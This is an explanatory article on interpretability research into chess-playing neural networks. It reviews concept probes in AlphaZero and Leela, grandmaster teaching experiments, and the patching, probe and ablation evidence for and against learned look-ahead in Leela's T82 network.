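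An earlier preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports how well the method finds known concepts from labelled positions. At layer 19, the inequalities held for 99% of unseen examples for concepts about the presence of a piece, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. A random vector would satisfy them for about half of the examples.

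The preprint also contains the most direct test of whether AlphaZero uses a concept. The team changed the activations *z* to

(1 − α) z + αβ (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v

which moves them towards the concept vector, and checked whether the policy then solved more puzzles on that concept's theme. It did, and vectors that had done better on unseen examples produced larger gains.

However, the formula also shrinks the original activations. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the value of β that worked best, it multiplies them by 0.9 and adds a vector 0.1% as long. The shrinking is the same whichever vector is added, so it can't by itself explain why the better vectors helped more. But the better and worse vectors belong to different puzzle themes, which may respond differently to the shrinking. Repeating the test with random vectors on the same puzzles would settle this.

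### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the new concepts to four leading grandmasters. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The team didn't name or describe the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
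|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, White plays a bishop to g5 to provoke the pawn move h6, then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster played it to e3 at once. The extra pawn move weakens Black's king, and in one line this makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later.

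The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is treated as one observation, their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is probably real but much less certain than they suggest.

All four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's lines, so there was no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to expect surprising moves in general instead of learning the particular concepts, and they call the result a proof of concept.

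### Concept research on Leela and related networks

McGrath and colleagues write that sharing AlphaZero's weights is not currently technically feasible. Hammersborg and Strümke's *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) is the first place to look for a repeat of their probes on open networks. It applies its methods to large open-source chess models and cites both the AlphaZero study and the Leela project.

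Yoann Poupart, who wrote the lczerolens library, used sparse autoencoders in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) to look for concepts without defining them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for from the positions where it is most active. Poupart cites the papers that introduced the building blocks of Leela's later convolutional networks, so he probably studied one of those rather than a transformer.

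Researchers have mostly studied T82 without probing it for chess concepts. Jenner and colleagues trained probes on it to predict later moves, and Cruz studied its look-ahead on longer lines. Sandmann and colleagues did use Stockfish 8's concepts, but they measured how the moves favoured by each layer would change the concept values rather than probing for the concepts.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe and colleagues report features for forks and pins, but these features and the paper's measurements of attention come from Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves. For Leela-CF, they show only example attention maps. These maps show where information can flow between squares, but not whether the network's choice of move depends on it.

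To find features in Maia-3, the team trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It takes a square's token just before the feed-forward part of a layer and predicts that part's output:

features = ReLU(W · token + b − τ)

predicted output = V · features + d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and τ is a learned threshold that a feature must exceed to become active. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty for active features. The team applied this method to the fourth and fifth of Maia-3's eight layers, in an earlier saved copy of the network, and let features from the fourth layer help predict the output of the fifth. They obtained 8,192 features, with a mean squared error of 1.6%.

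The square tokens make these features easier to interpret because they show where on the board a feature is active. Suppose a feature is active in ten positions that all contain an open file, a pinned knight and a castled king. In a network with one list of activations for the whole board, the feature could represent any of the three. With square tokens, if the feature is always active on the knight's square, the pin is the best guess.

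Monroe and colleagues looked closely at the first 20 features of each layer. The features are in arbitrary order, so this is close to a random sample. They give a verdict on 38 of the 40:

- 29 have a single description, such as an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop, or a square from which the player's knight could give check.
- Two combine unrelated patterns. One of these is active for a rook in the corner and also for a possible move by a central pawn.
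- One is only partly interpretable, and six are not interpretable.

Two of the descriptions mention pins and none mentions a fork, so the forks that Monroe and colleagues mention must be among the other features. Two features in the same layer have nearly the same description: a square that pawns of both sides control. They may differ in a way the descriptions miss.

These descriptions are weaker evidence than a probe's score in one respect, because they are based on the positions where a feature is most active, and the feature may respond to something else when it is less active. A researcher could test the "pinned knight" feature by writing a program that detects such pins and comparing its output with the feature's activity on thousands of new positions. To find out whether Maia-3 uses the feature, they could set it to zero and see whether the predicted moves change as they would if the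 knight were not pinned.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that human concepts became harder for probes to decode in the deeper layers of another chess transformer, much as threats and material did in AlphaZero. Unlike Leela's transformers, this one has a separate input token for a move, so the result may not apply to Leela.

### What a repeat on Leela would take

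T82 would be a good choice for repeating the AlphaZero probes. Its 64 tokens of 768 numbers give 49,152 activations per layer, three times as many as AlphaZero's. A probe trained on all of them with a penalty on weights could have the same problem as McGrath and colleagues' probes. If a concept can occur on any square, the probe may learn it only for the squares where it is most common.

A researcher could train one small probe to predict whether the piece on a square is pinned from that square's token alone, and apply it to all 64 squares. The probe would have only 769 parameters, a weight for each of the token's 768 activations and a constant, and it would learn from pins anywhere on the board. The controls should include a copy of T82 with random weights, as in Jenner and colleagues' work, and a test on positions with equal material.

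Tracking how concepts develop during training would require checkpoints from a Leela self-play run. Schut and colleagues' method needs a tree search, which the open engine provides, and saved copies of the network to serve as students. In their studies of T82, Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues ran neither experiment and did not test whether people can learn the network's concepts.

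McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether human concepts appear in a network that has never seen a human game. Maia-3 is unsuitable for testing this because it learned from human games and could have picked up pins and forks from how people play around them. T82 and BT4 learned from games between engines, so finding the same concepts in them would support the conclusion about AlphaZero.

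## Look-ahead in a single forward pass: the patching, ablation and probe experiments

Concepts like pins and king safety describe the current position. Strong players also consider possible future positions, and a network that picks its move in a single forward pass might do something similar. Most of the evidence that T82 does this comes from three sets of experiments by Jenner and colleagues.

### What look-ahead predicts

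Erik Jenner, who led the study, gave a working definition of look-ahead to Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a podcast interview. The network represents which moves it is likely to make a little later, and it uses this to decide on its present move. Each half of the definition leads to a prediction:

- T82's activations contain later moves of the line, so a probe should be able to read them off.
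- The present choice depends on those activations, so changing them should change the policy.

The definition concerns particular moves. A general tendency to expect an attack on the king would not count.

In the knight sacrifice from the puzzle set, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. If T82 looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move when it chooses the knight move, and removing that information should make the knight move less likely. A network that judged moves only by simple features of the current position would not use information about the rook move.

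Several algorithms fit this definition. T82 might work backward from the checkmate on h4 to a way of making it possible, or forward from the knight move to a good follow-up. Jenner told Filan that the experiments don't distinguish between the two. The experiments also follow a single line of play, so they don't test for internal search, which would compare several lines.

The team chose where in the network to look by guessing that T82 stores information about later moves on the squares of those moves, which are d4 and h4 in the example. If the guess had been wrong, the experiments could have found nothing even in a network that looks ahead.

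Jenner and colleagues' first idea was to probe for whole future positions. In the forum post announcing the study, they explain that this is hard because a linear probe's success may depend on how the researcher encodes the future position as numbers. It's also unclear which position to look for when several are plausible.

### Patching one square at a time

In the first experiment, the team copied one square's token at one layer from a run on an altered position into the run on the original. In the example, the two positions differ only on h6. The team patched in tokens such as the one for h4 after layer 10 and measured how far each patch lowered the log odds of the knight move. With 64 squares and 15 layers, each puzzle allows 960 such patches.

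In the example, the square with the largest effect is h6 in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers.

The architecture explains why patching h6 and g6 has an effect. The two inputs differ only on h6, so at first only that token can carry the difference. At the end, T82 computes the knight move's logit from the tokens of the knight's starting square and its destination, g6. The architecture doesn't similarly explain the effect at h4, whose only obvious connection with the knight move is that the rook lands there two moves later.

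The same pattern holds on average over the 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 ± 0.04, where the margin is two standard errors. To turn this into a probability, suppose that T82 gives the move 50%:

log odds before = log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0

log odds after = 0 − 1.88 = −1.88

odds after = e^(−1.88) = 0.153

probability after = 0.153 / (1 + 0.153) = 13%

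The same reduction has a different effect on a move that T82 strongly prefers:

| Probability before | After a reduction of 0.55 | After 1.5 | After 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 18% | 13% |
| 75% | 63% | 40% | 31% |
| 95% | 92% | 81% | 74% |

Before the patch, T82 gives every solution in the puzzle set a probability of at least 50%. A reduction of 1.88 would make a 50% move unlikely, but a 95% move would still be T82's first choice. We therefore can't tell from the average how often the patch makes T82 play a different move.

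For comparison, the team excluded the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves, then took the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle. In layer 10, these maximums average 0.55 ± 0.01.

This control is demanding because it can use a different square in each puzzle, chosen after the results are in. If e5 has an effect of 0.9 in one puzzle and b7 has 0.2 in another, the control averages 0.55, although neither square is consistently important. The third move's target square, which the team fixed in advance, still has more than three times the control's effect. General damage from patching can't explain this difference, and neither can the possibility that every position has some important square and h4 happens to be it.

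However, the patch doesn't show what information the h4 token contains. It could be the rook move itself, or only that the line from h4 to the king is open.

### The head that links the third move to the first

Information on h4 can affect the knight move's logit only if an attention head carries it to one of that move's two squares. The team therefore patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. Patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

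The name means head 12 in layer 12. Jenner and colleagues call this the 12th layer, but their plots number the layers from 0 to 14, so it is probably the 13th of 15. Anyone looking for the head in the code will need to check which numbering applies.

Vasil Georgiev, a co-author, first noticed the head and guessed what it does. One of its 4,096 attention weights controls how much information the head moves from the third move's target square to the first move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the example). This weight is the largest of the 4,096 in 29.8% of puzzles, compared with about 0.02% if the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares.

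To test whether the output depends on this weight, the team set it to zero and changed nothing else. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, a large effect for one of about 1.5 million weights.

As a control, they kept that weight and set the other 4,095 in the head to zero, which had a much smaller effect. If L12H12 mattered for some unrelated reason, or if any damage to it were harmful, zeroing nearly the whole head should have done more harm than zeroing one weight. Jenner told Filan that completely switching off another, randomly chosen head also had a very small effect.

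Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", meaning from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. "Time" here refers to the order of moves in the game, since everything happens in one forward pass. The description fits the patching results, in which the third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target square dominates after layer 12.

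L12H12 is probably not the only route. Zeroing its key weight has an effect larger than 1.5 in only a small part of the puzzles, whereas patching the third move's target square has an average effect of 1.88. Other heads may account for the rest of the effect, which the study does not rule out.

### Heads that follow piece movement

Choosing the knight move because of the rook move also requires some assessment of what the rook would do on h4. The team inspected attention patterns in random positions by hand and found 78 heads, out of 360, that could help with this. Squares attend to each other along knight moves in 22 of these heads, along bishop moves in 27 and along rook moves in 29. These piece movement heads are spread fairly evenly over the layers.

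They saw weaker signs of heads for other pieces and left those out. King heads are hard to study because the first move in these puzzles is rarely a king move. Pawns move and capture differently, and separate heads seem to handle moves and captures. There are at most a handful of queen heads, and the team suspects that T82 mainly combines rook and bishop heads instead.

In a rook head, every square can take information from the squares a rook's move away. With a rook on h4, the important square would be the black king's. If T82 uses rook heads to work out the consequences of the rook move, the king's square, among others, has to take information from h4 in those heads.

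The team tested this by blocking the information that leaves the third move's target square:

1. They took the piece that makes the third move and selected the heads for that piece. For a rook, these are the 29 rook heads.
2. In each of these heads, they set to zero the weights with which other squares draw on the third move's target square, h4 in the example.
3. They kept the weight between the third move's source and target squares, d4 and h4. T82 could then still represent the rook move itself, but not what follows from it.

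For a rook, this removes about 1,800 weights, or roughly 0.1% of all the attention weights in a pass.

The example puzzle shows which weights the ablation removes, but it was not in this test because its line ends with the third move. The test used only puzzles with longer lines, which leave T82 some consequences to compute after the third move. In 60% of these puzzles, the ablation lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5.

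Both controls had little effect. The first blocked the same square in the heads for the other two types of piece. For a rook on h4, these are the knight and bishop heads, 49 in all, so this control removes more weights than the main test. The drop in the main test therefore doesn't come from blocking the square in just any set of heads. The second control blocked a random square in the matching heads, which shows that removing this many weights from rook heads isn't generally harmful.

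The result is less clear about which way the information flows. The blocked weights include the one with which the first move's target square draws on the third move's target square. If the piece could move between those two squares, the matching heads may also carry information back to the first move, as L12H12 does, and blocking that flow could account for part of the effect. Repeating the test with this weight left in place would separate the two explanations.

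Jenner and colleagues also expect these heads to have simpler uses, such as identifying what a piece currently attacks. The ablation shows that T82 needs them in these puzzles, but not that look-ahead is their main function.

### A probe for the third move

The interventions show that the third move's target square is important, but not that T82 represents which move comes third. For this, the team trained a probe that scores pairs of squares in the same way as L12H12:

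P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ (U · h(y)) · (V · h(t₁)) + c ]

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the first and third moves, and h(y) is the token of square y at the layer in question. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce a token from 768 numbers to 32. The probe combines the two reduced tokens into a score for each of the 64 squares, as an attention head combines a query and a key. The probe is called bilinear because its score multiplies learned combinations of two tokens.

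The constant c is a learned bias. As printed, the formula adds the same c to all 64 scores, so it cancels out in the softmax. It can affect the output only if the code learns a separate c for each square.

In the example, t₁ is g6, which T82's policy already provides. The probe then scores every square as a possible destination of the third move. With invented numbers, suppose h4 scores 6, d8 scores 3 and the other 62 squares score 0. Softmax gives h4 a probability of e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³ + 62), or 83%, so the probe correctly predicts h4.

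A second probe of the same form, with its own tables, finds the source square from the target square:

P(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax over y of [ (U′ · h(y)) · (V′ · h(t₃)) + c′ ]

It should answer d4 for h4. During training it receives the true target square, and in testing it receives the first probe's answer.

The team trained separate probes for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy mostly rises through the layers and peaks at 92% ± 1 after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues describe this figure in the text as the accuracy for predicting the third move, but in the plot's caption as the accuracy for the target square alone. If the caption is right, accuracy for the whole move can't be higher than this, because the probe must also get the source square right.

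The control is the same probe trained on a copy of T82 with random weights. It finds the target square in 15% ± 2 of puzzles, compared with 1.6% for random guessing among 64 squares, so some information about the third move is easy to get from the board and the first move. The first probe has about 49,000 weights and learns from fewer than 16,000 puzzles, so it might have learned to solve the puzzles itself. The control's low accuracy shows that it can't do so from an untrained network's activations, so T82's training must have made the third move much easier to read off.

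This still leaves open how much of the prediction the probe computes itself. For example, the h4 token might encode that a rook can reach h4 and would attack the king from there. The probe might then learn that the third move usually lands on such squares, even though T82 has not singled out one move.

The puzzle filter also makes the task easier, because it keeps only puzzles where the opponent's reply is obvious, which leaves a single third move to find. Accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions.

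Jenner told Filan that he would be wary of claims about how T82 works if the probe were the only evidence. The probe is clearly about future moves but shows only a correlation. The patching and ablation experiments show causal effects, but connecting them with look-ahead takes some interpretation.

One could combine the two by removing the probe's direction from T82's activations and checking whether T82 still finds the first move. Jenner said this often harms T82's play, but that random changes do about as much harm, so the test is uninformative. A better test would be to add a direction from the probe to make T82 choose a specific different move, but the team had no such result at the time of the interview.

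### The value output

The experiments so far measure how the interventions affect the policy. In the conference version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues also measure the effect on the value output, using the log odds of a win, log(p_win / (1 − p_win)). The results are similar overall. L12H12 again matters, with a reduction of 0.49, and they describe it as just as important for the value as for the policy. The only new finding is that another head, L14H3, seems very important for the value, though it did not stand out for the policy.

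Similar results are unsurprising, because the policy and value outputs share all 15 layers. But the third move's target square matters even for the value output, which uses all 64 tokens and treats no move's squares specially. The square's importance therefore can't be explained only by the way the policy output uses the tokens of two squares for each move.

The June 2024 preprint has no value results or discussion of king, pawn and queen heads. Its figures for the main experiments match those in the conference version. Jenner and colleagues call their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the preprint and "clear evidence" in the conference version, and readers may see either phrase quoted.

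### When the first two moves land on different squares

In the example, the knight and the pawn that takes it both land on g6. In 17% of the puzzles, or about 3,800, the first two moves land on different squares. For example, a queen could give check, the king step aside and a rook give checkmate elsewhere.

Jenner and colleagues report each experiment separately for the two groups. The effects are generally much weaker when the squares differ, though most follow the same pattern. Judging by the scales of the plots, the largest average effect from patching a single head is below 0.2 when the squares differ and above 0.4 when they are the same.

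When the squares differ, zeroing the 4,095 other weights in L12H12 does more harm than zeroing the weight between the third and first moves' target squares. On the whole set, zeroing that single weight did more harm than zeroing the thousands of others. Zeroing the 4,095 weights also does more harm here than on the whole set, which is true of no other ablation. The team suggests that L12H12 may have a different function in these puzzles, and a less important one, since patching its output has little effect there.

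Cruz sorted the puzzles more finely, by which moves land on the same square, and patched the heads again. L12H12 has its largest effect, 0.73, when the first two moves share a square and the third lands elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When the first two squares differ, no head has a strong effect. In three-move lines, L12H12 therefore seems specific to one kind of tactic, a capture followed by a move to another square, and it would be a mistake to cite it as T82's general mechanism for look-ahead.

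### The missing second move

The rook's move to h4 is checkmate only after the pawn has left the h-file, so a player who calculates this line has to take the pawn capture into account. The experiments give little evidence that T82 does. Patching does not show that the squares of the second move are especially important.

In most puzzles this is hard to judge, because the first and second moves have the same target square. But the result is the same in puzzles where the squares differ. There, the second move's target square is one of the "other" squares in the patching experiment, and patching it has far less effect than patching the first move's. The team also zeroed the attention weight in L12H12 with which the second move's target square attends to the third's. This had even less effect than zeroing the corresponding weight for the first move.

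Jenner and colleagues don't know why. Besides the reply being so obvious in these puzzles, they suggest that a patch may suppress the reply without making the first move look worse. If T82 no longer took the pawn capture into account, the knight on g6 would survive, and the knight move would look at least as good as before. The experiment measures the drop in the log odds of the correct move, so it would miss this.

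There are also signs that T82 represents the opponent's reply. In their post, Jenner and colleagues mention a head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but they didn't study it systematically and left it out of the paper. Cruz found that probes can recover some information about this second move from T82's activations, although patching shows no significant direct role for the move when its square is distinct. Nobody has shown that the network uses this information to choose the first move.

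The low importance of source squares is just as puzzling. Cruz also found that they have negligible effects. In the example, patching d4 should reveal any information there that T82 needs and that differs between the two runs. T82 may still use the rook's location, which patching can't detect because the rook is on d4 in both the original and the altered position. But the result suggests that T82 stores its assessment of the rook move mainly on h4.

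### How often the effects appear

The effects vary widely across the thousands of puzzles averaged. Jenner told Filan that they tend to be large where they occur, often lowering a move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but that some puzzles show no effect. The team examined some of the puzzles with no effect by hand and could usually find a reason, though he conceded that this shouldn't necessarily convince anyone else.

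The choice of positions matters even more. Jenner and colleagues report in their post that early experiments on ordinary tactical puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects. The results became cleaner once they removed the puzzles that a weak network could solve. The mechanisms are much less common in random positions, though they give no figures and call this observation anecdotal.

In the interview, Jenner guesses that T82 always looks ahead to some extent, because a network probably can't switch such a mechanism off completely. In many positions, simple rules of thumb would be enough to find the move, so blocking the look-ahead would change nothing. Patching and ablation can't confirm the guess in those positions, because they would also show no effect if the network weren't looking ahead at all. A probe doesn't depend on the network's output, so it could in principle detect look-ahead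 that T82 doesn't need. But it would need many ordinary positions with a single predictable third move, and most positions don't have one.

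## Look-ahead, internal search or pattern recognition: what the experiments can tell apart

In many puzzles, T82's first move depends on information at the square where its third move would land. T82 could get that information by recognising a familiar tactic, working out a single line of play, or working out several lines and comparing them.

### Three hypotheses and their predictions

The stored-patterns hypothesis is that T82 learned a huge number of tactical configurations in training, each paired with the move that usually works. A pattern can include conditions about later moves, such as a rook having a safe square. T82 would have learned these conditions from examples of the same tactic, so it would fail when a new position adds a condition that never occurred with that tactic in training.

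The look-ahead hypothesis is that T82 computes a particular later move and its consequences, using components that serve many different tactics. For example, a component that determines which squares a bishop can reach would help in any line where a bishop matters. T82 could then handle positions that combine familiar elements in ways absent from its training data.

The internal-search hypothesis is that T82 works out at least two lines, evaluates each in some way, and chooses its move by comparing them. Look-ahead alone doesn't require this comparison, a distinction Jenner draws in a forum post with colleagues. A network that follows one promising line and, if the line fails, falls back on a move that merely looks safe would be using look-ahead but not search.

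| | Stored patterns | Look-ahead along one line | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Squares of later moves matter in tactics that training covered | Squares of later moves matter in tactics of all kinds | Squares of rival lines matter too, and improving a rival line weakens the chosen move |
| Probes | Can read off the usual follow-up of a known tactic | Can read off the later move even in unfamiliar combinations | Can read off later moves of several lines and an evaluation of each |
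| New positions | The network plays a familiar tactic even when an unfamiliar detail refutes it | The network avoids the refuted tactic, up to some depth | The network also picks the better of two unfamiliar lines |

Jenner's working definition of look-ahead is broader than the one in the table, and would include a memorised tactic that contains its follow-up. Much of the dispute is therefore about how general T82's mechanism is.

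### A network that has memorised the sacrifice

In the comments under Jenner and colleagues' post, a critic describes how a network might memorise the knight sacrifice on g6 together with its follow-up, the rook's checkmate on h4. It would first learn that the knight move is often right when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It would then learn that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can block the check on h6, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

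This network would reproduce most of the 2024 results:

| Result for T82 | Would the memorising network show it? |
|---|---|
| Patching h4 makes the sacrifice less likely | Yes, because the pattern has conditions on h4 |
| Zeroing the attention weight that carries information from h4 to g6 has a large effect | Yes, if the conditions reach the knight move by that route |
| Blocking information that leaves h4 in the rook heads has a large effect | Yes, if the pattern includes the rook's attack on the king |
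| A probe can read off h4 as the third move's target, but not from a network with random weights | Yes, because the network learned the follow-up together with the sacrifice |
| The same heads do these jobs in many different tactics | Not necessarily, because separate memories could use separate heads |

The last row is the best evidence in the study against pure memorisation. The team made this point in the comments, citing mainly the attention heads and, less confidently, the probe. The critic replied that a pattern-matching network would also have general circuits for simple facts, such as which squares a piece can reach, but would combine them using rules specific to each tactic.

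### The argument from the causal results

Laid out in steps, the argument for look-ahead runs as follows:

1. If patching a square lowers the odds of the best move, the square held information that T82 needed.
2. In the middle layers, patching the third move's target square has a far larger effect than patching most other squares.
3. The square matters because the third move lands there.
4. The information at that square is about the third move and its consequences.
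5. Nothing except look-ahead would plausibly produce all these effects.

Step 1 follows from how patching works, and step 2 is a measurement that Sandmann and colleagues have since repeated with similar results. The control with the other squares supports step 3 well. The critic can accept this step too, since a multi-move pattern would naturally include conditions on the squares where later moves land.

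For step 4, the probe provides only a correlation, and the experiment with the piece movement heads needs some interpretation. Step 5 is the weakest. Jenner told Filan that look-ahead was the only explanation the team could think of, and he conceded that it's hard to be sure there is no other. Multi-move patterns are another explanation. The argument therefore supports look-ahead in Jenner's broad sense much better than it supports the general mechanism in the table.

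### The critic's test with composed problems

In September 2024, the critic published *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* on the forum LessWrong. The post tests T82's behaviour using its value output. If a Leela network finds the first move of a mating combination by calculating the mate, its value output should give a high probability of winning. If it only recognises a promising pattern, that probability could be moderate or low.

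The critic collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. Composers design such problems to be hard to guess, and their positions look unlike those in ordinary games. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, the critic had 54,424 left. In many of these, the task was to find the fastest win in a position that White wins easily anyway, and Leela isn't trained to do that. The critic therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, including 1,274 mates in fewer than ten moves by White.

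The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. Three further findings look bad for look-ahead:

- The network solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although longer lines are harder to calculate.
- For the mates it solved, it predicted a win with a probability of about 40% regardless of length. For those it failed, the figure was about 30%.
- When White was far behind in material, the average predicted probability of a win fell to zero even in problems that the network solved.

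The finding about length is weak evidence. The critic suggests that shorter problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves in which to place the surprise. Surprising first moves would also make these problems harder for a network with look-ahead. A mate in four takes seven moves, counting each side's turn as one, which is about the furthest anyone has claimed T82 looks ahead. Look-ahead of that depth would help with mates in two or three but would not make a mate in five easier than a mate in nine.

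The low win probabilities are harder to reconcile with look-ahead. A mate in two is only three moves long, counting both sides' moves, and the evidence for look-ahead is strongest at that length. If the network had calculated these mates, its win probabilities should have been far higher.

A reply from the study's side suggests that the critic's problems were too hard. The network may often have chosen the right first move because it looked natural, without working out why it won. The study used a weaker network to filter such cases out of its puzzle set. The critic had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it selects problems on which transformers do badly.

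The critic concedes that the results fit a mixture in which the network relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps, but thinks they rule out calculation as a substantial part of the network's skill. The team replies that look-ahead quite plausibly contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, but disputes that such specific problems can rule out a larger contribution. The test does show that a correct first move is poor evidence of calculation. Repeating it on problems whose first move a small network misses would answer the main objection.

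### Memory and calculation as a continuum

The two sides also disagree about whether patterns and look-ahead are different in kind. In its reply, the team describes a range of lessons a network could learn from training data in which a bishop can prevent a rook's checkmate on h4 by dropping back to h6. The network could apply the lesson only to that exact case, or extend it to rook mates anywhere on the h-file, to rook mates on any file, to mates by a bishop, or even to a rook trapping a queen. The team places T82 somewhere in the middle, between a look-up table and a tree search without any heuristics, and guesses that most of T82's weights store knowledge and patterns.

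The critic expects that a network that learned to search should, at some point in training, begin to discard some of its stored knowledge. This is because a search algorithm needs less stored knowledge than pattern recognition, which improves by storing more. Small networks trained on artificial tasks sometimes discard knowledge in this way when they switch from memorising examples to using a general rule. The critic doubts that this happens in Leela.

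The critic proposes a thought experiment to distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition. A network learns to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced checkmate, but the checkmate examples leave out one tactic. A network with look-ahead could still follow the moves it has learned and find the mate at the end, while a pattern-matching network would miss it. The team replied that the result would depend on how broad the tactic is and how much computation the two outputs share. If both outputs are small additions to a large shared network, the checkmate output could be right without any look-ahead.

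Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a related experiment on a different network, a transformer with 270 million weights. They trained it on Stockfish's best moves, after removing every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles containing such positions and 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. Each set had 1,000 puzzles, so the gap could be due to chance.

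An extra queen usually leaves a tactic's geometry intact, though, so stored patterns would often work here too. On much stranger boards, where White had up to four rooks and 15 knights against a lone king, the network matched Stockfish's top choice only 2% of the time, and about 10% of its moves were illegal. The network therefore handles modest changes but not extreme ones, as one would expect from something in the middle of the continuum.

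### What Jenner claims

Jenner's claims are narrower than either side of this debate might suggest. He began the project fairly convinced that a network this strong had to do something like search. In the personal part of the post he wrote with colleagues, he says the evidence for look-ahead was stronger than he had expected, but the team made little progress in understanding how T82 works. He had assumed they would need to understand the network's algorithms to find such evidence, but they found it without that understanding.

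He strongly suspects that T82 sometimes compares several lines. The team had anecdotal evidence for this but couldn't turn it into systematic experiments. Any such search would probably be specific to chess and rely heavily on rules of thumb, and it wouldn't need an explicit representation of winning as a goal. He adds in the comments that the results could not establish whether T82 is directed at winning or at some other objective that usually coincides with winning. Much of T82's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which the experiments hardly cover.

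### Later moves in Cruz's experiments

Cruz, whose study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, extended the experiments to lines of five and seven moves. In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's target square lowered the odds of the first move. The size of the effect depended on where the last three moves landed:

| Where the last three moves land | Example group | Effect of patching the last square |
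|---|---|---|
| Twice on one square, then on another | 11223 | Strong |
| On three different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| On one square, then twice on another | 11233 | Weak |

The strong case follows the same pattern as the knight sacrifice, but one turn later. The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player continues elsewhere. Cruz found the same order among the three cases for the third move. For the seventh move, the weak case again came last, but the other two were about equal.

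The attention heads mostly follow the same scheme. In group 11223, L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's target square to those of the third and first moves. In three groups of seven-move puzzles, it also helps slightly to carry information from the seventh move's target square to the first's. In some five-move lines, L12H17 plays this role instead. L12H17 matters more in lines without checkmate, and L12H12 in lines that end in checkmate.

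Cruz concludes that T82 has learned mechanisms that respond to a pattern of squares, whichever turn it occurs on. This is the best evidence so far that T82 hasn't memorized each tactic separately, because a head that handles the third move of one line and the fifth move of another must be fairly general. But Cruz also reports that group 12334 doesn't fit the scheme, and that L12H12 seems to do something else entirely in group 12344.

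In T82, which heads are important depends on the pattern of squares in the line and on whether the line ends in checkmate. This looks more like a collection of partly general mechanisms, each suited to a family of tactics, than a fully general algorithm. A program that calculates variations works the same way whether or not the opponent recaptures on the same square.

The experiments behind the claim that T82 processes "board states up to seven moves ahead" concern the squares where pieces land, not whole future positions. They count the present move as the first, so the seventh move comes six turns later. The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker than for the fifth, because the effects are small and the probe did only slightly better on T82 than on a network with random weights.

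In puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, Cruz's probes also found the opponent's fourth move harder to read off than the player's own fifth. A move-by-move calculation would need the fourth move before the fifth, whereas a stored attacking pattern could contain the player's moves without the replies. But the puzzle filter only requires the opponent's first reply to be obvious, so the fourth move may simply be less predictable.

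### Two lines at once

To test whether T82 considers alternatives, Cruz used the 609 puzzles in which its policy is split between two first moves, A and B. Patching the target square of B consistently raised the odds of A, and patching the target square of the third move in the line starting with B often did too. The same held with A and B swapped. Cruz concludes that T82 considers more than one sequence of moves.

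However, part of this effect is simple arithmetic. Policy probabilities add up to one, so anything that weakens B automatically strengthens A. Suppose T82 gives A and B 48% each and all other moves together 4%, and a patch lowers B's logit by 1 without affecting anything else:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 69% |
| B | 48% | 25% |
| All other moves | 4% | 6% |

The log odds of A rise by 0.88, although nothing about A has changed inside the network. A's probability is still 12 times that of the uninvolved moves. If T82 compared the two lines before its output stage, weakening B should change this ratio. Cruz reports only log odds, which depend on both this ratio and B's probability.

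Patching B's third move still suggests that, within one forward pass, B's first move depends on B's follow-up and A's first move depends on A's. That goes beyond the 2024 experiments, which followed a single line. But a network that recognised two memorised tactics in the same position would produce the same result. Cruz acknowledges that the study can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

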